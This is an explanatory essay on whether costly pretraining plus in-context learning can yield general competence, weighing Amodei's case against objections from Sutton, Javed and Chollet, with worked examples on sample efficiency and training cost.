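# Pretraining and in-context learning as a route to general competence

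## What pretraining, in-context learning and sample efficiency mean

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Its developers train it once, on trillions of words and at great expense, and then release it. After that, the model takes on new tasks by reading what its users give it, such as an instruction, a few examples, or sometimes a whole manual. The network itself usually doesn't change when it does this. Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, and in-context learning is improvement at a task from the material the model is given. Researchers disagree about whether the two together can substitute for people's ability to pick up a new skill from little experience, and so about whether they are a reasonable route to general competence.

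An experiment in *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the disagreement. The researchers gave models short prompts in an invented notation. In one prompt, four lines each attach an ending to a made-up word: "-il" for small, "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. Three more lines combine endings, so that "small one gib" becomes "gib-il-um". The last line gives "big many wug", a combination that no earlier line shows, and leaves the answer blank. The right answer is "wug-or-nak", but a model that copies the most similar example writes "wug-or-um". The researchers drew the words and endings afresh for every prompt, so a model could not have memorised the answer from its training text.

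OLMo-2-7B, an open model of about seven billion parameters, eventually passes this test. Its developers published copies of the model saved at many points in training, so Yang and colleagues could find out when it gained the ability. With four answers to choose from, the model beat chance only after reading about 1.5 trillion tokens. (A token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, on average somewhat shorter than a word.) It wrote the right form unaided after about 3.6 trillion. The learning was very fast if one counts only the prompt, since seven lines were enough to teach a notation that had never existed before, but very slow if one counts from the start of training, since the model needed trillions of tokens before it could learn from those seven lines.

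### How developers train and adapt a model

A network's weights, or parameters, are the numbers inside it that training sets. During pretraining, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly so that the network would have given a higher probability to the token that did come next. The penalty on each token is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct token. The penalty is therefore one bit when *p* is 1/2 and eight bits when *p* is 1/256.

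Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* that this single score depends on everything that makes a person likely to continue an utterance in a particular way, including common word pairs, knowledge of the world, the speaker's mood and what the speaker wants. A network can lower its penalty by learning any of these that leave a trace in text. This is the basic reason why such a narrow exercise can produce broad abilities.

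In post-training, the next stage, developers keep changing the weights until the model is fit for use. They do this partly through reinforcement learning, in which the training procedure rewards good outputs. A foundation model is any model that has learned from broad data in this way and that people can adapt to many tasks. They can adapt it in two ways: by fine-tuning, which changes the weights further using data from the task, or through the context window, which leaves the weights unchanged. The context window is the text and other input that a model can take into account at one time.

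*Bridging the Knowledge Void* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuning with in-context learning on Cangjie, a programming language that Huawei first released in June 2024 and that has little public code. A specialist model fine-tuned on Cangjie code solved 35% of 155 programming problems. Three general models with fixed weights, which could consult the official documentation and run trial code within a context window of 128,000 tokens, solved 63%, 74% and 82%. The comparison is uneven because the specialist was built on a much smaller model and had no access to the documentation or a compiler. It still shows that adapting in context is a serious alternative to fine-tuning, at least where training data are scarce.

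The two stages differ enormously in cost. The usual estimate of the computation needed for training is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The six comes from counting arithmetic operations. To make a prediction, the network performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. To work out how each weight should change takes roughly twice as much again, which brings the total to six. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, give the figures for GPT-3, the model that OpenAI built in 2020: 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, hence 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ operations. The formula ignores attention, the part of the computation that relates tokens to one another, which typically accounted for less than a tenth of the total in models of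 that time.

Processing a prompt takes two operations per parameter per token, compared with six for training. GPT-3 had a context window of 2,048 tokens, so anything it learned from a prompt took at most about 7 × 10¹⁴ operations. Its training took some 440 million times as many.

### GPT-3 and the two loops

The idea that a language model might learn from its prompt became prominent with GPT-3. Until then, the standard practice was to pretrain a model and then fine-tune it separately for each task on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues saw needing so many examples as a practical burden and as a sign that models lacked an ability people have, since a person can usually do a new language task after a brief instruction or an example or two.

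They proposed that pretraining already supplies the remedy, and they described the process as one loop inside another. The outer loop is training itself, which changes the weights over the whole body of text. The inner loop takes place within a single context and changes no weights. Ordinary text sometimes contains a run of similar items, such as a column of sums or a list of words with their translations, and a network predicts the later items better if it can work out the pattern from the earlier ones. Training on such text therefore improves the inner loop. This is a case of meta-learning, which means training on many tasks in order to learn new ones faster. *When Context Sticks* (2026) repeats this description almost unchanged, adding that what adapts in the inner loop is the model's internal representation of the task.

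Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 with an instruction alone ("zero-shot"), with one worked example ("one-shot"), and with as many examples as would fit in its context, typically 10 to 100 ("few-shot"). In the few-shot setting, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers with 100% accuracy and three-digit numbers with 80%, but its accuracy fell to about 25% on four digits and about 10% on five. Memorisation does not explain the successes, since only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions appeared in a search of the training text, and the model often made mistakes such as forgetting to carry a one. But GPT-3 does not seem to have had a firm grasp of addition either, because its accuracy fell as the numbers grew longer.

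A less formal test used made-up words. Given a definition of "to screeg" as swinging a sword at something, GPT-3 wrote "We screeghed at each other for several minutes", making up its own past tense. Word puzzles gave firmer evidence. In one, GPT-3 had to recover a word from a version with stray punctuation between the letters. It succeeded 8% of the time from an instruction alone, 45% after one example and 67% after a hundred, so the examples helped. But with words spelled backwards, it stayed below 1% however many examples it was given.

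Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a task "from scratch" from the examples or only uses them to identify a task it had met in training. They thought that tasks with nonsense words were probably closer to learning from scratch and that translation clearly was not, since nobody can learn French from a few dozen sentence pairs. They added that even for people, it is unclear how much is learned from scratch. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) cites later experiments in which models did a task accurately although the examples in the prompt had random answers. In such cases the model cannot have learned the task from the examples and can only have used them to identify which task was wanted. There are several competing theories of what the network computes when it learns or identifies a task from examples.

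Researchers also disagree somewhat about how broadly to use the term. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains in-context learning through worked examples in the prompt, and says that zero-shot prompting involves no learning in the traditional sense. Lampinen and colleagues define the term much more broadly. They hold that some kind of in-context learning occurs wherever the best predictor that has seen the whole sequence would beat the best predictor that sees only the current item and its position. Under this definition, learning from worked examples is one narrow case, and working out what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big" is another.

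The broad usage is better here because models do learn from plain description. It would be odd to say that a model learns a rule from three examples but not from a sentence that states it. Zimmerman and colleagues described fictional languages to several models, using rules chosen to go against the patterns of ordinary text and giving no sample output. Performance varied considerably between models, but each rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and some translations matched the answer key exactly.

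### Why sample efficiency depends on the prior

Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. It has a definite value only relative to a stated prior, which is what the learner already knows or assumes before it starts the task.

Suppose that one of 1,024 equally likely rules generates a sequence, and that each example eliminates half of the rules still in play. A learner who starts with all 1,024 needs ten examples to find the right one. A learner who knows beforehand that the rule is one of four needs two. The second learner looks five times as efficient, yet both draw exactly the same inference from each example. Bayes' theorem puts the point in general form. If π(ℓ) is the probability that a learner gives to a hypothesis ℓ in advance, then after data *y* its probability is

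*p*(ℓ | *y*) ∝ π(ℓ) × *p*(*y* | ℓ).

Only the last factor depends on the data. If π(ℓ) is large enough, almost any amount of data is sufficient, but no amount is sufficient when π(ℓ) = 0.

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, apply this to the comparison between children and language models. A child becomes fluent after tens of millions of words, while a modern language model trains on tens of trillions, about a million times as many. They argue that the gap reflects how much prior knowledge each brings to the data, not anything about language itself. They offer little evidence for this in children, but they tested it in machines. They trained a fairly small model (300 million parameters) on sequences generated by randomly drawn programs. Each sequence came from a different program and none contained a word of any real language, so the model could do well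 only by working out each new "language" from the start of its sequence. They then fixed the weights and fed the model Wikipedia articles in six languages. Computers store text as bytes, which have 256 possible values, so a model guessing at random would need eight bits to encode each byte. After a million bytes of context, the trained model needed between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte, depending on the language.

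A million bytes of English is less than 200,000 words, so this model is strikingly sample-efficient if we count only the Wikipedia text it saw, although predicting bytes is far short of fluency. But it had first trained on 150 billion synthetic tokens, which gave it its prior. The experiment shows that a model can get a good prior for language from data that contains no language, but not that it can do so with little training.

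The sample efficiency of ordinary models can be counted in the same two ways. Brown and colleagues wrote that GPT-3 had moved closer to human sample efficiency at test time, but still saw far more text in pretraining than a person sees in a lifetime. A critic of the recipe counts all that text as data the model needed to learn a task, while a defender treats it as equivalent to what evolution and upbringing give a person and counts only the data that comes after pretraining.

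An experiment can remove only part of the prior. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,899 expert-written tasks that depend on 500 bodies of new or obscure material, also written by experts, including the legal system of a fictional country and invented programming languages. Without the material, a model solved under 1% of the tasks. With it, the best model, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The difference is a fair measure of what the context contributed for models of early 2026. The models knew nothing of the fictional statutes beforehand, but their ability to read a statute came from pretraining, and no control could remove that ability and still leave anything to test.

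### Two meanings of general competence

"General competence" can mean doing most tasks well or being able to learn any new skill quickly. The two tend to go together in people, which may be why writers rarely define the phrase, but a language model can have one without the other.

*EsoLang-Bench* (2026), for example, contains 80 programming problems easy enough that the top models of March 2026 solved all of them in Python or JavaScript. On the same problems in strange languages, such as one modelled on Shakespeare's plays, the models scored between 0 and 11%. Public repositories in these languages are at least 340 times scarcer than in Python. Some of the drop must come from the languages themselves, which their inventors made hard on purpose and which would slow down a good human programmer too. Still, the models' excellent Python results were a poor guide to how readily they took up a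 new language.

In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) write that after release a model can perform the tasks it learned in training but gains no new abilities beyond its immediate context. They compare this to anterograde amnesia, a condition in which a person keeps old memories but cannot form new ones. The analogy is apt, though a context window can now hold much more than such a patient can keep in mind. They also argue that pretraining is itself a form of in-context learning, with the entire training set as the context. On that view, the outer loop (pretraining) and the inner loop (in-context learning) do the same kind of thing at different speeds, and current models lack any learning at speeds in between.

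Much of the dispute about pretraining depends on what people mean by competence. If they mean doing most tasks well, slow learning matters little to a developer who pays once to train a model that millions of people use, provided that the training was broad enough. If they mean acquiring new skills quickly, as François Chollet does in his formal measure of intelligence, a high score on familiar tasks may show only how much training experience the developer paid for.

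The Cangjie result means something different on each view. The best model in Shen and colleagues' test solved 82% of its problems in a language with hardly any public code, which is competent work by most standards. But it started every problem with the same weights and no record of earlier ones, so it had to find what it needed in the manual afresh for each of the 155 problems.

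## The case for training once at great cost and adapting in context

A worker who has to consult the manual afresh for every problem is only slightly handicapped if they read very fast and already know most of what the job requires. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took roughly this view of current AI systems in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He has a commercial interest in the answer, but the argument does not depend on who makes it.

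### Amodei's comparison with evolution

Amodei said that he had held the basic idea since 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In it he argued that what matters is how much computation a developer uses, how much data, how good and varied the data are, how long training lasts, and whether the training objective keeps rewarding improvement at any scale, while clever new techniques matter little. Suitable objectives include predicting the next token and reaching a goal in reinforcement learning. The other two of his seven factors concern numerical stability, and the list does not include a special algorithm for learning from little experience.

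He acknowledged to Patel that models need far more data than people. Pretraining uses trillions of tokens, and nobody sees trillions of words. He called this a "genuine puzzle" that he could not fully explain, but guessed that it probably doesn't matter.

Amodei argues that a person's lifetime of reading is the wrong comparison for pretraining. A language model starts as random numbers, whereas evolution has already connected the regions of a newborn's brain to particular inputs and outputs. Pretraining therefore has to supply some of what people inherit as well as some of what they learn. Amodei places both pretraining and reinforcement learning between human evolution and learning within a lifetime. He places in-context learning between the learning a person does over months or years and the learning a person does on the spot.

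Breadth of knowledge and the context window make up for the lack of learning on the job. Amodei remarked that a pretrained model knows more than he does about samurai, baseball and low-pass filters, and he thought that breadth alone might make models better than people at everything. He described in-context learning as a somewhat weaker and shorter-term version of what an employee learns at work, and pointed out that a window of a million tokens holds days or weeks of human reading. That is about right, since a person reading 250 words a minute would take 67 hours to read a million words.

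Together, Amodei said, these "may just be enough" to produce what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning AI systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners. He added that he wasn't sure and that there might be gaps. He also said that Anthropic was working on continual learning (lasting improvement from experience during use) and that there was a good chance of solving it within a year or two. So he expects the present recipe to get most of the way, but his forecast doesn't depend on it being sufficient.

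The analogy with evolution is a reply to anyone who just compares the number of words a model learns from with the number a child does, but it is much weaker evidence that the learning a model can still do after pretraining is good enough. Amodei placed the stages on his ladder by judgement, not measurement, and he granted that some human ways of learning have no counterpart in a model. The most obvious is what a person learns over several months in a job. Behrouz and colleagues had the same gap in mind when they compared models to patients who cannot form new memories.

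Patel pressed him on this. Patel's video editors spend months learning his tastes and his audience's, and he asked when a model would do the same. For years he had tried to give language models simpler text tasks, such as choosing the best clips from a transcript. The models did "a seven-out-of-ten job", and he couldn't help them improve as he could an employee.

Amodei answered with an example from programming. A new engineer may need six months to understand a company's code, but a model can read the code into its context and start work. He said the model's unfamiliarity with the code was not among the main complaints he heard about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Patel replied that programmers are unusual in having written nearly everything down, because the code itself serves as a memory that few other jobs have. Amodei thought a capable enough model could build a similar record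 for video editing by studying past interviews, edit histories and audience reactions, and by questioning the staff.

Each man seems to be right about his own example. If a record exists, or somebody can make one cheaply, reading it can replace a good deal of experience. How many jobs fit that description is an empirical question that the interview did not settle. Amodei also expects longer context windows to widen the range of such jobs.

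### When pretraining pays for itself

Behind the comparison with evolution is a simpler argument about sharing a cost. Suppose that learning a task from scratch takes *m* examples, and that a model pretrained on *P* examples needs only *n* more for each new task. Learning *K* tasks separately takes *Km* examples. Pretraining first and then adapting takes *P* + *Kn*. Pretraining is the cheaper course when

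*P* + *Kn* < *Km*, or *K* > *P* / (*m* − *n*).

Suppose, for illustration, that pretraining takes *P* = 10 billion examples, learning a task from scratch takes *m* = 1 million, and adapting the pretrained model to a task takes *n* = 100. The break-even point is 10 billion divided by 999,900, or just over 10,000 tasks. A developer who wanted a model for only fifty tasks would need far fewer examples to learn each one from scratch. For a million tasks, pretraining and adapting takes 10.1 billion examples, while learning each task from scratch takes a trillion, so pretraining saves about 99%. With *K* tasks, the average is *P*/*K* + *n* examples per task, which falls as more tasks share the model.

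The number of tasks needed to break even hardly depends on *n*. If the model needed 10,000 examples for each task instead of 100, the break-even point would rise only from about 10,000 tasks to about 10,100. The recipe is therefore worthwhile as long as in-context learning needs far fewer examples than training from scratch, even if it is inefficient by human standards. But the argument doesn't show that the model can learn tasks with little data. If only ten examples exist, a learner that needs 10,000 will fail, however many examples it saves on other tasks.

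The formula also treats *n* as the same small number for every task. The whole argument depends on this assumption, which holds only if new tasks lie within reach of the prior that pretraining has built. For a task entirely out of reach, pretraining saves nothing, so *n* is as large as *m*, the denominator is zero, and no number of such tasks will make up for *P*. With fixed weights the result can be worse, because the examples have to fit in the context window and may not help even if they do. GPT-3, for example, failed with words spelled backwards no matter how many examples it was given. If one task in ten is within reach and the rest gain nothing, the break-even point in the illustration rises from about 10,000 tasks to about 100,000.

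A defender of the recipe can respond by making pretraining broader, and Amodei cites the early GPT models as evidence that this works. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on what he remembered as about a billion words of fiction, and getting better at predicting fiction did not make a model much better at predicting other kinds of text. He said general ability appeared only with GPT-2, whose training text came from all over the web. He recalled giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern. It was in effect performing a linear regression, though not very well, and it had never seen that exact problem. He expects training by reinforcement learning to broaden in the same way, but others dispute this.

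These first-hand recollections are good evidence that broad training extends what a model can do, but they don't show how far. A house-price table may pose a problem the model hasn't seen, but the format is old, and web-scale text contains many tables.

### Copying a trained model

A trained model can be copied, so a thousand copies need only one *P* between them, whereas a thousand engineers each need their own education. People inherit the results of evolution at birth, but schooling and work experience have to begin again with each person. If pretraining supplies part of what people get from schooling and experience, the developer has to provide that part only once, and every copy starts with it.

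Patel added that an employer can try out a model and then hire as many copies as needed, with no risk that the next one turns out worse, and that each copy can read a company's messages and files in minutes. He meant this as an objection, because if models are so much easier to take on than people, employers ought to be replacing people with them quickly, yet they still pay more than $50 trillion a year in wages. Amodei blamed the ordinary friction of large organisations, such as legal review, security checks and the need to persuade several layers of management. That explains why a big food company is slow to adopt a programming tool, but not why Patel, who has no such layers to persuade, was still hiring people for tasks that consist of reading and writing text.

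Fixed weights also limit the benefits of copying. The copies share whatever the model learned in training, along with any gaps. What one copy works out during a task stays in its own context, and the others benefit only if a person or a program records it and gives it to them.

### Earlier experiments in learning to adapt

Reinforcement learning researchers tried accepting slow training in exchange for fast adaptation well before language models made the idea familiar. In 2016, Duan, Schulman and colleagues described one such method in *RL²: Fast Reinforcement Learning via Slow Reinforcement Learning*. They used a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from each step to the next. At every step, the network received the agent's current observation, its previous action, the resulting reward and a signal if the attempt had ended. The researchers kept the internal state through several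 attempts at the same task and cleared it only when a new task began.

A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusted the weights over many randomly generated tasks to increase the total reward across all attempts at each task. A network can do well on that measure only by using its early attempts to find out what the task is and its later attempts to apply what it learned. At test time the weights stayed fixed, so any improvement between attempts had to come from the network's internal state. Brown and colleagues' two loops for GPT-3 have the same structure.

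One set of tests used "bandit" problems, in which a player faces several slot machines with unknown odds and must balance trying new machines against playing the best one so far. On freshly drawn problems, the trained network came close to strategies that mathematicians had designed for these problems. It did clearly worse than the best of them in the hardest setting, with 50 machines and 500 plays. When the researchers trained the same network to imitate that strategy, it caught up, which suggests that the weakness came from the slow outer training and not from a limit on what the network could represent.

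In the other notable test, the agent had two attempts to find a target in each maze, which it saw from a first-person view. After training on small mazes, it took an average of about 52 steps to reach the target in a new small maze on its first attempt and 39 on its second. In mazes larger than any it had trained on, the average fell from about 180 steps to 152. The agent therefore learned something from a single attempt, but it improved proportionally less in the larger mazes, and it sometimes searched again for a target it had already found.

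DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, presented in 2023 in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, did this on a far larger scale. The tasks took place in a simulated three-dimensional world and varied in terrain, objects, goals and the rules for what happens when two objects touch. The agent could not see some of these rules and had to discover them by experiment. The network was a transformer, the design that language models use, with a memory that covered several attempts at a task. An automatic procedure chose training tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at that point.

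The team then froze the weights and tested the agent on tasks held out of training, including thirty designed by hand. The agent improved within minutes, over a handful of attempts, and on the hand-designed tasks it improved about as fast as human players. Bigger networks, longer memories and larger pools of training tasks all helped it adapt.

These experiments show that slow training can produce a fast learner whose weights stay fixed after training. But in both, the training rewarded adaptation directly, whereas a language model acquires it as a by-product of predicting text. The Adaptive Agent's new tasks also took place in the same simulated world as its old ones, with the same kinds of objects and rules. Its results are therefore convincing for tasks within reach of the prior but provide no evidence about tasks outside it.

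### What pretraining costs now

In practice, developers measure *P* in arithmetic operations, not examples. By the formula in the previous section, GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports a disclosure by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶. That limit is about 320 times the figure for GPT-3. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, the user backslashN relays a clarification from Anthropic that the 10²⁶ figure includes post-training. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, points out in the same discussion that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

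Prices are harder to find. According to an Anthropic statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model that was also below 10²⁶ operations, cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, Josh You reports for the research group Epoch AI in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That sum covers much more than pretraining. Still, a final training run is only part of what a model costs to develop, and a developer has to pay for training again with each new model.

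The other half of the picture is that the same ability gets cheaper every year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast. They began by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, on the assumption that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve in the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. They then related a model's capability *C* to the number of operations *F* in its training:

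*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*.

Here *k* is the return on extra computation, and *b* stands for the quality of the algorithms. To separate the two, they estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family the developers had used the same recipe at several sizes, so differences in capability should come from computation alone. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a fixed level of capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

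exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

By this estimate, better algorithms would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year without any increase in computation. That is a little over half the frontier's actual rate of 0.55 units a year.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The value of *k* is based on three families of four models each. The Llama 2 models give an estimate of a fourfold yearly gain, while the Llama 3.1 models give a twentyfold one. Ho and colleagues give an overall range from no gain to a factor of fifty. They also assume that better algorithms help equally at every scale of training, which they lacked the data to check. Still, Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, also said that much of the recent improvement came from algorithms and that outsiders had overestimated how much computation Claude models needed, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*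 (2026).

If *P* really falls sixfold a year and the other terms stay the same, the break-even point of 10,000 tasks in the illustration drops to about 1,700 after one year and to fewer than 300 after two. This makes the recipe a more attractive investment, but it doesn't make models better at learning from little data, because the estimate covers the computation used in training, not the amount of text. A more efficient network can use fewer operations to train on the same number of tokens.

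It is less clear than it used to be how much of a model's competence comes from pretraining and how much from what developers do afterwards. Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from pretraining a predictor on a very large body of data. He measures progress by pretraining loss, the average penalty per token on text the model has not trained on. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that it does not account for reinforcement learning.

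Kaplan's data show that pretraining loss does not capture all of a model's capability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability, as Radar Digital reports. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, but GPT-4.5 scored 137 and o3 scored 149. This second comparison is rough because the tests used different settings.

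Loss can also fall much faster without a matching speed-up in capabilities. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined figures OpenAI published for thirteen of its models and found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. The models' measured capabilities have not sped up to match. This may be because OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, and a model can become much better at predicting one company's code without improving as much at everything else.

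This is consistent with Amodei's view, since he counts reinforcement learning as part of the same expensive stage and expects it to follow the same laws. It is harder to reconcile with the view that predicting text and reading a prompt are sufficient by themselves, because the index rose by ten points between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet while the models' ability to predict text barely changed.

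## The case that general competence requires efficient learning from experience

Slow learning is acceptable when many uses share one pretraining run, provided that a developer can do most of the learning before anyone uses the model. Critics of this approach doubt that this is possible, but for different reasons. Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed believe that a system must keep learning for as long as it is in use. François Chollet cares how much skill a system gains from a given amount of experience, whether or not its weights change. Steven Byrnes thinks the brain runs a learning algorithm that nobody has found yet, and Ilya Sutskever thinks people generalise far better than models do. Patel makes the practical complaint that models don't get better at their jobs. A future system could satisfy one of these critics completely without satisfying the others.

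### A world too large to learn in advance

Sutton helped found reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. In July 2026 he and Javed, his former student, launched Oak Lab, a Toronto company, to build agents that learn from their own experience. Sutton wrote at the time that intelligence "is created and maintained from run-time experience" (BetaKit, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*). He also called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" (The Decoder, *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*).

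Javed and Sutton's main argument is what they call the big world hypothesis. Javed presented it in a March 2023 talk at the University of Alberta, which Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023) summarises. He said that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent lacks the capacity to represent the best solution and has to approximate it. According to the summary of a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they conclude that the agent must keep updating its approximations. In the interview, Sutton objected even to the phrase "continual learning", because he thinks all learning is continual.

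A toy example shows why a fixed solution does badly. Suppose an agent has to predict a number that is always 0 in the northern half of its world and always 10 in the southern half, and it crosses between the halves every hundred steps. The agent can store only one number and can't tell where it is. If it has to choose that number permanently, the best choice is 5, which gives a squared error of 25 at every step. If it instead stores the last number it saw, it is wrong only once after each crossing, by 10, so its squared error is 100 on one step in a hundred, or 1 on average. Although the rules of this world never change, the agent that keeps learning has 1/25 of the error because it uses its limited memory for the half it is currently in.

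A frozen language model is like the agent that stores 5. Its weights are a compromise among all the situations in its training data, but its user needs it to fit one company in one particular month. With room for two numbers and a compass, the toy agent could learn both halves of its world and stop learning. Sutton and Javed think that no real agent can ever learn its whole world this way, however large its model is.

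Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) set out to prove a version of this for agents of every size. Theorists of reinforcement learning usually treat the agent and its environment as separate, so they can always imagine an agent bigger than its environment. *The World Is Bigger!* instead places the agent inside its environment, which is an unbounded computation that can run any program. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid in which each cell turns black or white depending on its eight neighbours. An agent is a program that occupies a finite patch of this grid, so the grid is always larger than the agent.

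They gave this agent a goal they call interactivity. Roughly, its behaviour should be as complex as possible while still being predictable from its own past, where complexity means the length of the shortest program that would produce the behaviour. Whatever its capacity, an agent that stops learning does worse at this than it would have if it had kept learning.

Much of this result follows from the choice of goal. In their experiments, Lewandowski and colleagues measured interactivity as how much lower an agent's prediction error is when it keeps learning than when it stops, so an agent that has stopped learning scores zero by definition. Similarly, *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that researchers in this field should study environments with no fixed best policy, because finding such a policy would end learning. That is a sensible way to define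 the field, but it leaves open whether programming or accountancy is such an environment.

The same experiments also show a problem for Sutton's side. Deep nonlinear networks, which include today's models, had difficulty sustaining interactivity even though they could keep learning. Simpler linear networks did better, and improved as they grew. So letting an ordinary network keep updating its weights is not enough. Sutton says that the loss of old skills as a network learns new ones, a well-known part of the problem, is "totally curable" with the ideas behind a training method called continual backpropagation.

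Sutton has a separate objection, about what a model learns rather than how long it keeps learning. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Richard Sutton*, Patel suggested a compromise in which a language model supplies the prior and is then trained on experience. Sutton rejected this because, he said, a prior has to be about something, and nothing in the language-model framework defines what real knowledge is or what makes an action good. An agent that learns during its normal life needs a way to tell, from what happens next, whether it did the right thing.

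This describes pretraining fairly but a finished model less so, since reinforcement learning in post-training rewards some outputs over others. Also, a Bayesian prior only has to make later learning faster, which pretraining does for many tasks. But the rewards stop when the developer releases the model. After that, a user's complaint that an answer was wrong is just more text in the context, which the model may or may not use well.

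The big world hypothesis would lose most of its practical importance if a model with fixed weights, relying only on its context and notes, could do a changing job for a year as well as a copy whose weights its developers kept updating. Defenders of the recipe have some reason to expect this, because the model's context changes at every step even though its weights don't. The toy agent would do just as well if it kept its one number in a context window instead of a weight. Developers also replace their models every few months, which is a slow form of updating. To win the argument, Sutton and Javed need to show that the context is too small and the replacement too slow for the jobs people care about, which doesn't follow from the size of the world.

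### Chollet's measure of intelligence

Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, starts from a distinction between skill and intelligence. A developer can give a machine almost any amount of skill at a fixed task by writing enough rules or collecting enough data. The result may be very useful, but it is evidence of the developer's effort and says little about how the machine would cope with a different task. Chollet (2019) therefore defined intelligence, in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising from one to the other. In simplified form, the measure is the average over tasks of

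skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

The full formula also gives each task a weight according to its value and averages over the possible courses of training.

Chollet measures the last three quantities against the shortest program that solves the task to the required standard. Priors are the share of that program that the system has at the start, so they can't exceed 1. Generalisation difficulty is the share that the training data leave undetermined, which is zero if the simplest program that fits those data also solves the whole task. Experience is the information about the solution that the system receives, summed over all steps and divided by the information in the whole solution. It can exceed 1 because a slow learner may need to receive the same information many times.

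Take two learners with invented numbers. Both reach full skill (1) at the same task, and both know half the solution beforehand (0.5).

| | Quick learner | Learner with nearly unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 1 | 1 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Priors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Experience | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Score | 0.5 / 1 = 0.5 | 0.05 / 10 = 0.005 |

A test of skill alone would not distinguish the two learners, but the quick learner scores a hundred times higher for learning efficiency. Extra data lower the other learner's score by adding to its experience and by covering so many cases that little remains to generalise to. As the data grow without limit, the score approaches zero.

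Sharing one model among millions of users makes it cheaper but does not change this score. Counting pretraining partly as a substitute for evolution, as Amodei does, does not help much either. It moves some of the training from experience to priors, where it can count for at most 1, but priors are also in the denominator.

Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a job. As a practical substitute, Chollet designed a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to require only knowledge close to what people are born with. If all test-takers have roughly the same prior knowledge, differences in how quickly they pick up a new puzzle are some evidence of how well they learn.

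People may decline to adopt a definition of intelligence, but it can't be false in the way a prediction can. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient skill acquisition is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that so broad a notion reduces to it. A defender of pretraining and in-context learning could object more bluntly that employers pay for skill and a system that already has the skill doesn't need to acquire it, but this objection fails once the employer has a new kind of task.

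Chollet also made a testable prediction about such tasks. In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, he compares a trained network to a static database. He argues that a language model memorises millions of small text-processing programs during pretraining, and that what people call in-context learning consists of fetching one of them and reapplying it. He writes that the model is "helpless" when a problem has no direct equivalent in its training data. In his example, a network learning by trial how to reach the moon would need tens of thousands of launches or more to find the right settings, while engineers with a theory of physics need one or a few.

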